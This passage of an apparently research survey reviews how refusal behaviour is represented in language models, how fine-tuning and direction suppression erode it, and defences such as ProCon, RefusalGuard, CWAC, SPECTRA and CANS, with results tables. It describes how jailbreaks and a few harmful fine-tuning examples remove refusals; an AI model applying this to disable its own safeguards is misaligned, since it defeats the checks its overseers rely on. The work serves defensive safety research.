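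The model's mistakes showed that its activations reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming response at the last token before the answer. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

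This is only a correlation, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a causal test. Pushing activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. They added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so this direction changes how the model classifies a request. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it mostly makes the model sound like it is refusing.

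The distinction helps explain how some jailbreaks work. Certain types sharply reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar failure across languages, where a probe could often still detect harm in the activations even though the model did not refuse. The distinction could also explain why the activation scanner AMS failed to flag the uncensored model DarkIdol.

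A detector and a steering vector may therefore belong in different places. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 by persuasion. It identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. A developer could also train the model to connect the two signals more closely. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this, aiming to make refusal harder to suppress when the model has recognised harm.

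### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as a missing file or a question about their childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, from hate speech to incomplete requests, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

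Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusals. For example, the direction from questions about human experiences produced reminders that the model is not a person, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

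At the strengths used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Any two directions look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. The tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was also similar at those strengths, although directions from the categories unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

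Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with a shared core. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one style or subject. As a toy example, let the first number in each vector represent the shared core and each of the others represent one category. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured, and adding either one increases the core by the same amount. The average of 11 such directions has 1 in the first position and only 1/11 in each of the others, so averaging leaves mostly the core.

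The suppression experiments support this account, with some inconsistencies. Suppressing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. Suppressing a direction from a single category usually stopped far fewer, and in Gemma never more than about 14%. But the paper also states that suppressing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% in its table for that direction. Arditi and colleagues also found much larger effects from one direction, so the weak effects of the single-category directions need replication.

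### Whether a location has to be unique

Researchers who build safeguards around particular neurons, weights or directions can reply that a location only has to be useful. Training the safety neurons made models much harder to jailbreak, whether or not another dataset would have yielded the same neurons. An operator can steer along one refusal direction without knowing about the other four. The critics largely accept this. Li, Su and colleagues say they are diagnosing how consistent the methods are, not denying that the methods work.

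The reply is convincing for safeguards that need only one effective place, such as a steering vector or a probe. It is weaker for freezing, which has to cover nearly everything refusals depend on. If a model normally uses five mechanisms to produce refusals, freezing one may preserve only some of its refusals.

Li, Su and colleagues suggest several explanations for the unstable regions. Safety may be spread across the network and depend on the input, a region may exist but lack sharp boundaries, or other neurons may take over when a developer constrains the ones in the region. Overlap scores can't distinguish these explanations because they compare which components searches select without testing what those components do.

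A better experiment would use ten datasets, each about a different kind of harm, to find ten sets of safety neurons in one model. The researchers would then switch off different groups of neurons in separate runs: those common to all ten sets, those found with only one dataset (drug requests, say), an equal number of random neurons, and an equal number of neurons that matter for ordinary tasks. After each run, they would measure refusals for all ten kinds of harm, over-refusal and general capability, using a grader that recognises nonsensical answers.

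If safety occupies one region with blurred edges, switching off the shared neurons should stop refusals of every kind and do little other damage. If different harms have different regions, switching off the neurons specific to drug requests should mainly affect refusals about drugs. If safety is inseparable from general ability, switching off any group that stops refusals should also lower the capability scores. And if some neurons can replace others, switching off two groups together should stop many more refusals than the sum of their separate effects.

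Researchers could give several copies of one base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each, and then repeat the experiment on every copy. This would show whether the location depends on the base model or on the training run. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B share safety heads, which suggests that the base model at least partly determines the location.

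## Which safeguards survive fine-tuning

If refusals depend on more of a network than any search finds, fine-tuning can weaken them in many ways. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training on a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's refusal training, and that harmless data sometimes weaken it too. Wei and colleagues note that the problem often affects closed models as well as open ones.

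Most recent defences, like the repairs made after fine-tuning, work only if whoever trains the model applies them. They can therefore help against accidental damage and harmful data uploaded to a company's fine-tuning service, but not against someone who downloads the weights and deliberately removes the safeguards.

### What harmless data do to newer models

Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens safeguards in newer open models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples disrupted refusals in several of them, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), the safety score of Qwen3-8B fell from about 5 to below 1 during training on 5,000 harmless examples. Most of the fall came only after the weights had changed a lot, so a short or gentle run may do much less damage.

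Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, compared harmful and harmless data on Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA. The original model's attack success rate was about 7%. The ranges below cover three sets of harmful requests:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 69–75% |
| School maths problems | 34–39% |
| Medical exam questions | 33–38% |
| General instructions | 35–40% |

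Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples damaged safeguards about twice as much as fine-tuning on a whole harmless dataset. Larger size gave no protection, at least up to 14 billion parameters. A Qwen model of that size complied with 70% to 76% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same ten examples. All of these models are open, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies host.

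How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the direction in which it moves the weights, as well as the distance. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), one fine-tuning run raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.1 percentage points, while random changes of the same size to the weights produced no detectable rise. In another run, harmful answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points even though the model got better at its task, summarising articles. These results suggest that fine-tuning does not weaken refusals simply by damaging the model.

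One possible explanation is that some harmless examples change the weights in ways that counteract safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, avoiding the examples that conflicted most with safety training reduced the attack success rate from 83% to 54.2% in one comparison. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but the model trained without those examples still complied more than half the time.

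### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

The obvious defence is to find the weights that refusals depend on and stop training from changing them. Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat in 2024. They ranked its weights by their safety scores, froze the highest-ranking ones, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards:

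| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Deleting less than 3% of this model's weights stopped it from refusing, but freezing more than three times that share during fine-tuning did almost nothing to preserve its refusals. Even with two-thirds of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed nearly all refusals. The improvement with ten examples may have little to do with safety, since a model with fewer trainable weights might just learn more slowly. Freezing randomly chosen weights for comparison would have shown whether this was the reason.

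Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights, a hypothesis another group had proposed earlier. Suppose that on a harmful request, the frozen weights give "I'm" (the start of a refusal) a score of 3, while the trainable weights give "Sure" a score of 1. The model refuses. Fine-tuning data consist mostly of helpful answers, so training might raise the score for "Sure" to 4. The model would then comply, even though the frozen weights still give "I'm" a score of 3.

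A safeguard in frozen weights can also fail because the input to those weights changes. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on medical text. At the layer examined, the output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than in the original model. Almost all of that loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, so freezing the layer's own output weights would have prevented very little of it.

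Freezing whole layers has had mixed results. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested SPPFT, which freezes a block of middle layers, on Llama 2 7B. In fine-tuning on harmless data, SPPFT reduced the attack success rate from 61.2% to 47.4%. When 100 harmful examples were added to the data, the rate was higher with the layers frozen (76.2%) than without (67.1%). *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same method helped Llama 2 more, reducing the average share of unsafe answers from 52.5% to 24.5% on three harmless tasks.

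A host can instead let every weight move but limit the direction of the changes. Like Safe LoRA, *AsFT* defines an alignment direction as the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model stays safe when its weights move fairly far along this direction, but quickly becomes unsafe when they move in the direction of harmful training. During training, *AsFT* penalizes any part of the update that departs from the alignment direction.

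Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a news classification dataset with 20% harmful examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 46.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.0% with Safe LoRA and 6.0% with *AsFT*. Peng and colleagues found a much higher rate with *AsFT*, 38.5%, using film reviews with only 5% harmful examples. They fine-tuned all the weights by default, whereas Yang and colleagues used LoRA for their main tests, so a limit that works with one fine-tuning method may not work with the other.

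### Drift of the refusal direction

Changes to a model's weights affect its behavior through its activations, so several groups have tried to protect the activations directly. Du and colleagues first measured how much the refusal direction changes during harmless fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on about 17,000 reasoning problems and ordinary dialogues. At intervals, they recomputed the direction from harmful and harmless requests and calculated its cosine similarity to the original.

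The direction drifted in all three models. It moved most during the first pass through the data, probably because the loss is high at first and the updates are large. Drift was strong in the layers near the output in every model, though in Qwen it was strongest in the middle layers. Du and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, leaving the feed-forward weights unchanged, so changes to attention alone were enough to move the direction.

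Their defence, *ProCon*, records how far each training token's activation $x$ extends along the original refusal direction $r$ (scaled to length 1), then penalises any change:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{tokens}} \big|\, r \cdot x_{\text{now}} - r \cdot x_{\text{start}} \,\big|$$

If $r = (1, 0)$, an activation that moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1) adds 2 to the penalty, because it has moved 2 units along $r$. One that moves from (1, 1) to (1, 4) adds nothing, because it has not moved along $r$. The model can therefore keep learning without penalty as long as its activations don't move along $r$.

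A strong penalty throughout training made the models safer but worse at the task. Du and colleagues therefore applied a strong penalty only at the start, when drift is fastest, and then trained normally. This makes training longer, and the best length for the first stage varies between models. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples, since ordinary training data contain no harmful requests and so cover only one side of the refusal direction. The table gives average attack success rates, by a keyword count, after harmless fine-tuning:

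| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | *ProCon* | *ProCon* with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

All three models learned the reasoning task about as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. The safety examples alone reduced Llama 2's rate to 35.3%, so both the examples and *ProCon* contributed on that model. On Llama 3, a competing method that doesn't use a refusal direction reached 11.0% with the same examples, close to *ProCon*'s 9.2%.

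Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the causes of lost refusals, because *ProCon* reduced both. But a penalty on changes to activations might also preserve refusals for other reasons. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared 20 fine-tuned models with the originals and found that drift was a poor guide to how much a model had deteriorated. Among models fine-tuned from the same small Llama, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, and some models had become considerably worse even though their direction had barely moved. That study measured the direction at only one layer in the middle of each network, so it could have missed the changes that Du and colleagues saw near the output. Still, a host can't certify a fine-tuned model as safe just because its refusal direction looks the same.

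### A weaker signal or a different geometry

Refusals could drop because harmful requests no longer produce a strong signal along the original direction, or because the model has started to use different directions. Suppose a model refuses when the first number in its residual stream is high enough, and a harmful request puts the stream at (3, 1). If fine-tuning moves that request to (1, 1), the signal has weakened, and adding (2, 0) would restore the refusal. If the request stays at (3, 1) but later layers now base refusal on the second number, pushing the stream along the original direction would not restore the refusal.

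Asif and Amiri measure the two separately. They start from the refusal cone, the set of directions that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found could all control refusal. Let the columns of $B_0$ be $k$ directions at right angles that span the original cone, and let $B_t$ hold the directions found again after $t$ steps of fine-tuning. For an activation $h$,

$$\text{signal} = \lVert B_0^{\top} h \rVert_2, \qquad \text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

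The signal is the length of the part of $h$ that lies in the original refusal space. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the overlaps between the old and new spaces, so drift is 0 if the spaces are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. With a single direction, drift is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity.

In one run on Llama 3.1 8B, the signal on harmful requests fell by 32% over 1,000 fine-tuning steps, drift rose from 0 to 0.31, and the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. Before fine-tuning, four refusal directions were about equally active on harmful requests. Afterwards, one accounted for nearly half of their total activation, which may make refusal easier to suppress. Because the signal and the geometry changed together, we can't tell from these measurements which of them caused the lost refusals.

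*RefusalGuard*, their defence, leaves the original weights alone and trains small edits to the activations. It penalises the part of each edit $\delta$ that lies in the refusal space:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert B_0 B_0^{\top} \delta \rVert^2$$

If the refusal space is the first of two numbers, the penalty is 4 for an edit of (2, 3) and zero for an edit of (0, 3). In the run described above, *RefusalGuard* held drift to 0.11 and the attack success rate to 12%.

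After training on maths, medical questions or general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 3.5% to 5.5% of harmful requests, compared with 33% to 40% after LoRA. It scored about two points lower on each task. After training on the ten harmful examples, it complied with 0.9% to 2.0%. Surprisingly, harmful data did less damage than school maths and the model ended up safer than it started, so the exact figures need replication, but the ranking of the methods was the same in all five models.

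### Limiting weights and activations together

*ProCon* and *RefusalGuard* restrict activations, while *AsFT* and freezing restrict weights. Peng and colleagues argue that neither kind of limit is enough alone. Take one layer with weights $W_0$ and input $h_0$, ignoring its curved function. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

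$$\Delta y \approx W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

A weight of 2 and an input of 3 give an output of 6. The output falls to 2 if a developer freezes the weight but earlier layers reduce the input to 1, and to 3 if the developer holds the input at 3 but lets the weight fall to 1. A limit on activations also covers only the prompts used to enforce it, so changed weights may produce quite different results on a new kind of harmful request.

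The argument has a gap. For a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if the weights before it change, so a strict enough limit on all the weights would also keep the activations from changing, although the model would learn very little. Peng and colleagues show that limiting only some of the weights can fail, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' experiment and with the weaker signal that Chhabra and colleagues traced to earlier layers.

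*CWAC* (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints) limits changes to both weights and activations. To constrain the weights, it records the inputs to certain feed-forward output matrices while the original model refuses harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of each weight update that would change the matrix's output on those inputs. To constrain the activations, it uses a sparse autoencoder to find 100 features linked to refusal, and penalises changes in those features on harmful prompts.

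Peng and colleagues also tested each half alone. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged here from their published scores after fine-tuning on film reviews, news classification and maths:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight limit only | Activation limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
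| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Combining the weight and activation limits worked best in three of the four models. In the fourth, Mistral, the weight limit worked better alone. Each limit alone prevented at least half of the unsafe answers, so the claim that either one fails alone is too strong. The tests used plain harmful prompts and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced jailbreaks might succeed more often.

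### Putting the refusal direction back

Sometimes nobody protected the model during training, and a company has to repair what it has. In a paper from November 2026, Chhabra and colleagues do this by writing the original model's refusal direction $r$ into the fine-tuned model's weights. Their method, *SPECTRA*, needs no further training:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the outputs that are most active when the model processes harmful prompts. Where the matrix would have written $h$ to the stream, it now writes $h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\,r$. Suppose the refusal direction $r$ is (1, 0), $\alpha$ is 0.5, and harmful prompts mostly produce outputs along (4, 3). If a harmful prompt produces the output (4, 3), the edit adds 2 along $r$, giving (6, 3). If a harmless prompt produces (3, −4), which is at right angles to (4, 3), the edit adds nothing. Without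 the projection, it would add 1.5 to the harmless prompt's output along $r$.

Chhabra and colleagues found that the original model's direction still worked in the medical version of Llama 2, and much better than one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. They compared the two using the simpler edit without the projection. Attacks that append an optimised string succeeded 31% of the time before the repair, 25% after it with the fine-tuned model's direction and 4% with the original model's.

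The original direction worked best at the layer where the search found the fine-tuned model's direction. Using it at the layer it came from gave an attack success rate of 20%. Both directions had weakened by similar amounts, but the original better distinguished harmful from harmless prompts at the last token before the answer. This suggests that fine-tuning had mostly weakened the signal in this model, and that later layers could still respond to the original direction.

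The full method gave these attack success rates in five publicly available models:

| Fine-tuned model | Optimised string, before repair | After | Harmful requests from the same field, before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
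| Gemma 2, finance | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The repair worked very well on Gemma 2 and only moderately on the legal and financial versions of Llama 2. Chhabra and colleagues tuned its strength for each model, so a company would need good safety tests to do the same. All five models had undergone ordinary fine-tuning for a profession. If a model was deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests, its later layers may no longer respond to the old direction, so restoring it might do nothing.

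### When someone wants the safeguard gone

Several of these methods still help against a customer of a fine-tuning service, who can upload harmful data but can't switch off the host's defences. When Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to Llama 2's training data, *ProCon* reduced the attack success rate from 67.1% to 39.8%, or to 15.2% when combined with safety examples. When Peng and colleagues made half of a film-review dataset harmful, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 82.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.8% with *CWAC*. The harmful examples in these tests were not designed to get around the defence, and a customer who knew how it worked might do considerably better.

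These results provide no evidence about cases where someone controls the training. Tests of tamper-resistant training and filtered training data are relevant there.

A developer can also put the safeguard in a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers. Fine-tuning the main model leaves the guard unchanged. But companies may fine-tune guard models too, and *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that fine-tuning them on harmless data weakens them in much the same way. The average attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, but was 3.6% when a correction was applied during the fine-tuning.

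The table compares the places where a developer can put a safeguard. "Harmful data" means a customer supplies harmful examples but the host controls the training. "Attacker" means someone who controls both the examples and the training.

| Place | What researchers tested | What it withstood | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, through refusal training | Harmless and harmful data, on open models of up to 14 billion parameters | Neither reliably; ten harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals | How the largest hosted models compare |
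| Single neurons (RSN-Tune) | Harmless maths data | Some of the damage | Harmful data |
| Selected weights, frozen | 10 to 100 harmless examples, on Llama 2 | Part of the damage from ten examples, and little of the damage from 100 | Whether freezing random weights would do as well |
| Selected weights, limited or repaired (*AsFT*, Safe LoRA, NLSR) | Harmless and harmful data | Often most of the damage, but results vary between studies | Which settings suit a new task |
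| Attention heads | Switching heads off, without fine-tuning | Not tested | Whether protecting these heads preserves refusals |
| Middle layers, frozen | Harmless and harmful data | Part of the damage from harmless data; no benefit in one test with harmful data | Why the results differ so much |
| Directions, protected during training (*ProCon*, *RefusalGuard*) | Harmless and harmful data | Much of the damage from both | Harmful data designed to evade the penalty |
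| Directions, restored afterwards (*SPECTRA*) | Harmless professional data, on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 | The original direction still increased refusals | Models deliberately trained to comply |
| Weights and activations together (*CWAC*) | Harmless data, and data up to half harmful | Most of the damage | Larger models and more advanced jailbreaks |
| Probes | Routine updates | Quantization; LoRA often caused large drops, which retraining the probe mostly repaired | Training designed to fool the probe |
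| Internal representations (circuit breakers) | Ten harmful examples; attackers | 22–27% attack success after the ten examples in one study, but 85% after attacks in another | How much the result depends on the model and the attack |
| Weights trained against tampering (TAR) | Attackers | Most attempts to recover knowledge, but few attempts to remove refusals | Attacks unlike those used in its training |
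| Training data (filtering) | Attackers, for up to 10,000 steps | Attempts to teach the missing knowledge | Attackers with more or better data |
| Separate guard model | Harmless fine-tuning of the guard itself | Attack success nearly doubled without a correction | Harmful data used to train the guard |

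## What each safeguard costs in general capability

A safeguard can resist attacks and survive fine-tuning but still make the model worse at arithmetic, translation or following instructions. Any method that changes weights or activations carries this risk because many parts of a network have more than one function, as the overlap between safety neurons and helpfulness neurons suggests. Several groups measured these losses in 2026, mostly for steering, and one derived a rule for keeping them small.

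### Choosing how much to change each neuron

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats the tradeoff as a budgeting problem. Its method, Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, multiplies each feed-forward neuron's activation by its own factor. A factor of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 1.4 strengthens it by 40%, and 0.6 weakens it by 40%.

To set the factors, the researchers estimate two numbers for each neuron $j$. The first, the benefit $g_j$, is the rate at which refusal becomes more likely as the neuron's factor rises. To estimate it, they collect 256 refusals written by the model, mark the first phrase in each that signals refusal (such as "not ethical"), and calculate how quickly the log-probability of that phrase changes with the factor. If $g_j$ is negative, raising the factor makes refusal less likely, so the method weakens the neuron.

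The cost $F_j$ measures how much the neuron matters for ordinary text. The unmodified model writes continuations of general-purpose passages, and the researchers calculate how sensitive the probabilities of those continuations are to the neuron's factor. With every factor at 1 the disturbance is zero, and a change in either direction can only increase it. For small changes, it therefore grows with the square of the change. If $d_j$ is the change in a neuron's factor, the problem is to maximise the total benefit without exceeding a budget $\epsilon$:

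$$\text{maximise } \sum_j g_j d_j \quad \text{while} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j d_j^2 \le \epsilon$$

Increasing $d_j$ slightly adds benefit at the rate $g_j$ and cost at the rate $F_j d_j$. In the best solution, the ratio of these rates is the same for every neuron. If it weren't, the developer could gain by taking some of the budget from a neuron with a low ratio and spending it on one with a high ratio. So $d_j$ must be proportional to $g_j/F_j$, and using up the whole budget fixes the constant:

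$$d_j = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/F_k}}\;\frac{g_j}{F_j}$$

Suppose a network has two neurons with benefits (1, 1) and costs (1, 4), and the budget is 0.1. The sum under the square root is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so the constant is √(0.2/1.25) = 0.4. The changes are 0.4 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second, for a total benefit of 0.5. Changing each neuron by 0.2 would use the same budget for a total benefit of 0.4.

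Wu and colleagues add a constant to each neuron's measured harm to general capability, so that a neuron with almost no measured harm doesn't get an enormous change. They then multiply each neuron's output vector by a factor, which they kept between 0.25 and 1.75 in the safety tests, and save the result in the weights, so the safeguard doesn't slow the model.

The cost formula ignores interactions between neurons. If two neurons with a cost of 1 do the same thing, raising both factors by 0.1 has the effect of raising one by 0.2. The true cost is 0.02, but the formula gives 0.01. Changing neurons that work together could therefore do more damage than the budget allows.

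### CANS against fine-tuning and other methods

Wu and colleagues compared CANS with several other methods on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Capability is the average score on MMLU (knowledge), BBH (reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Method | Llama 3 8B: attack success | Capability | Qwen3 4B: attack success | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14.00% | 68.87% | 15.50% | 74.48% |
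| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 2.75% | 65.07% | 8.00% | 74.12% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 14.75% | 60.23% | 14.00% | 65.06% |
| SN-Tune | 7.25% | 66.79% | 15.75% | 74.07% |
| Activation patching | 13.50% | 69.13% | 16.50% | 74.23% |
| AurA | 0.00% | 12.25% | 0.00% | 13.88% |
| Equal scaling of high-benefit neurons | 1.25% | 60.31% | 1.50% | 71.55% |
| CANS | 1.00% | 65.31% | 1.75% | 73.37% |

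On Qwen3 4B, CANS cut attack success from 15.50% to 1.75% and lowered general capability by 1.11 points. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered capability by 3.56 points. The comparison with equal scaling shows the value of considering capability loss when choosing neurons. Equal scaling chooses them by their benefit alone and reaches almost the same attack success rate on Llama, but it lowers capability by 8.56 points.

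AurA, a method for reducing toxic language, gets a perfect safety score but a capability score of 12%. This resembles the fluent-nonsense example in the first section, because a model with so little capability can't do much, whether harmful or useful.

The comparison between CANS and fine-tuning is closer than it appears in the table. For the steering methods, including CANS, the table gives the setting with the lowest attack success rate, regardless of its effect on capability. At a much smaller budget, CANS left attack success on Qwen at 10.00% and lowered capability by about 0.4 points. Fine-tuning reached 8.00% with a similar loss, so CANS has no clear advantage on Qwen when a developer wants only a mild effect. This selection rule also makes contrastive activation addition look especially bad, since no operator would choose a setting that loses nine points of capability for almost no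 gain in safety.

SN-Tune did much worse here than in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' own tests, which used different attacks. None of the three capability tests measures over-refusal, which matters for a method that directly makes refusal phrases more likely.

CANS also reduced toxic completions in Qwen from 19.17% to 1.00% with no loss of average capability, but it reduced false answers only from 32.50% to 29.75%. Toxic language and refusals contain characteristic words that the method can target. Truthfulness depends on the information stored in the model, so raising the probability of a few correct phrases may not help much with other questions.

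### How far an operator can steer

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives contrastive activation addition a fairer test by limiting the loss of capability in advance. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from each of seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

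The limit applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If accuracy falls by 0.5 points and the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 0.5, the setting fails the one-point allowance. Raj then froze the chosen settings and tested them on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
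| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With the one-point allowance, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may be sampling noise, since a one-point difference is hard to detect reliably with about 1,500 questions. An operator who can accept a three-point loss can usually find a setting that works, and allowing five points helps only a little more.

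Steering can reduce general capability far more when nobody limits it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses sparse autoencoder features and their strengths from a description of a behaviour. The tool steered Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while they reasoned through 171 knowledge questions. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Asking for the same style in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, though it also changed the style less.

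The loss depended heavily on the style. With the smaller model, steering for concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering for educational ones reduced it to 24.7%, about chance level. The researchers counted answers without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of the loss came from responses that never properly stated a choice. None of these styles is a safeguard, but the result suggests that letting a tool pick the features and strengths is risky.

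The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts that the model had to bring into its answers. It measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt on either model without also causing more side effects overall.

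The figures below are for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts. All three quantities are on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained steering method that varies its strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
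| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference-in-means, the usual way to find a refusal direction, had the smallest effect and the largest loss of fluency of these five. In four other languages its effect stayed the same, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, to 0.61. Full fine-tuning is harder to rank because Yang and colleagues tested it on only 13 concepts here, compared with 50 for the others.

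The success of prompting may not carry over to safeguards. Prompting is a natural way to get a model to mention a subject when the user doesn't object, but someone attempting a jailbreak will try to get the model to ignore its instructions. Most of these measurements don't include such a user.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Capability tests often ask for a single letter, whereas users mostly want written answers. A small disturbance may not change which letter scores highest, but a written answer gives it hundreds of chances to cause a mistake. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of sending the answer off course. A one-letter answer almost always survives, but a 200-token maths solution has an 18% chance of going wrong. (Real models sometimes notice a slip and recover.)

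Raj found this kind of hidden damage in settings that had met the three-point limit on the multiple-choice tests. On the GSM8K maths problems, which require written solutions, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. With only 64 problems per setting, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is hard to dismiss. Raj also discarded 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

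Steering also changed the behaviour less reliably in written answers than in multiple-choice tests. On a refusal scale from 0 to 4, written answers scored 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering meant to increase refusal. So a multiple-choice test can overstate the benefit of a steering vector as well as understate the loss of general capability.

### A small part of the vector that does much of the harm

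In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026), Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for these failures. They calculate how sharply the model's behaviour curves as the steering vector changes. A small change to the vector has a small, steady effect along most directions, but along a few "sharp" ones the later layers amplify it into large effects that vary between inputs.

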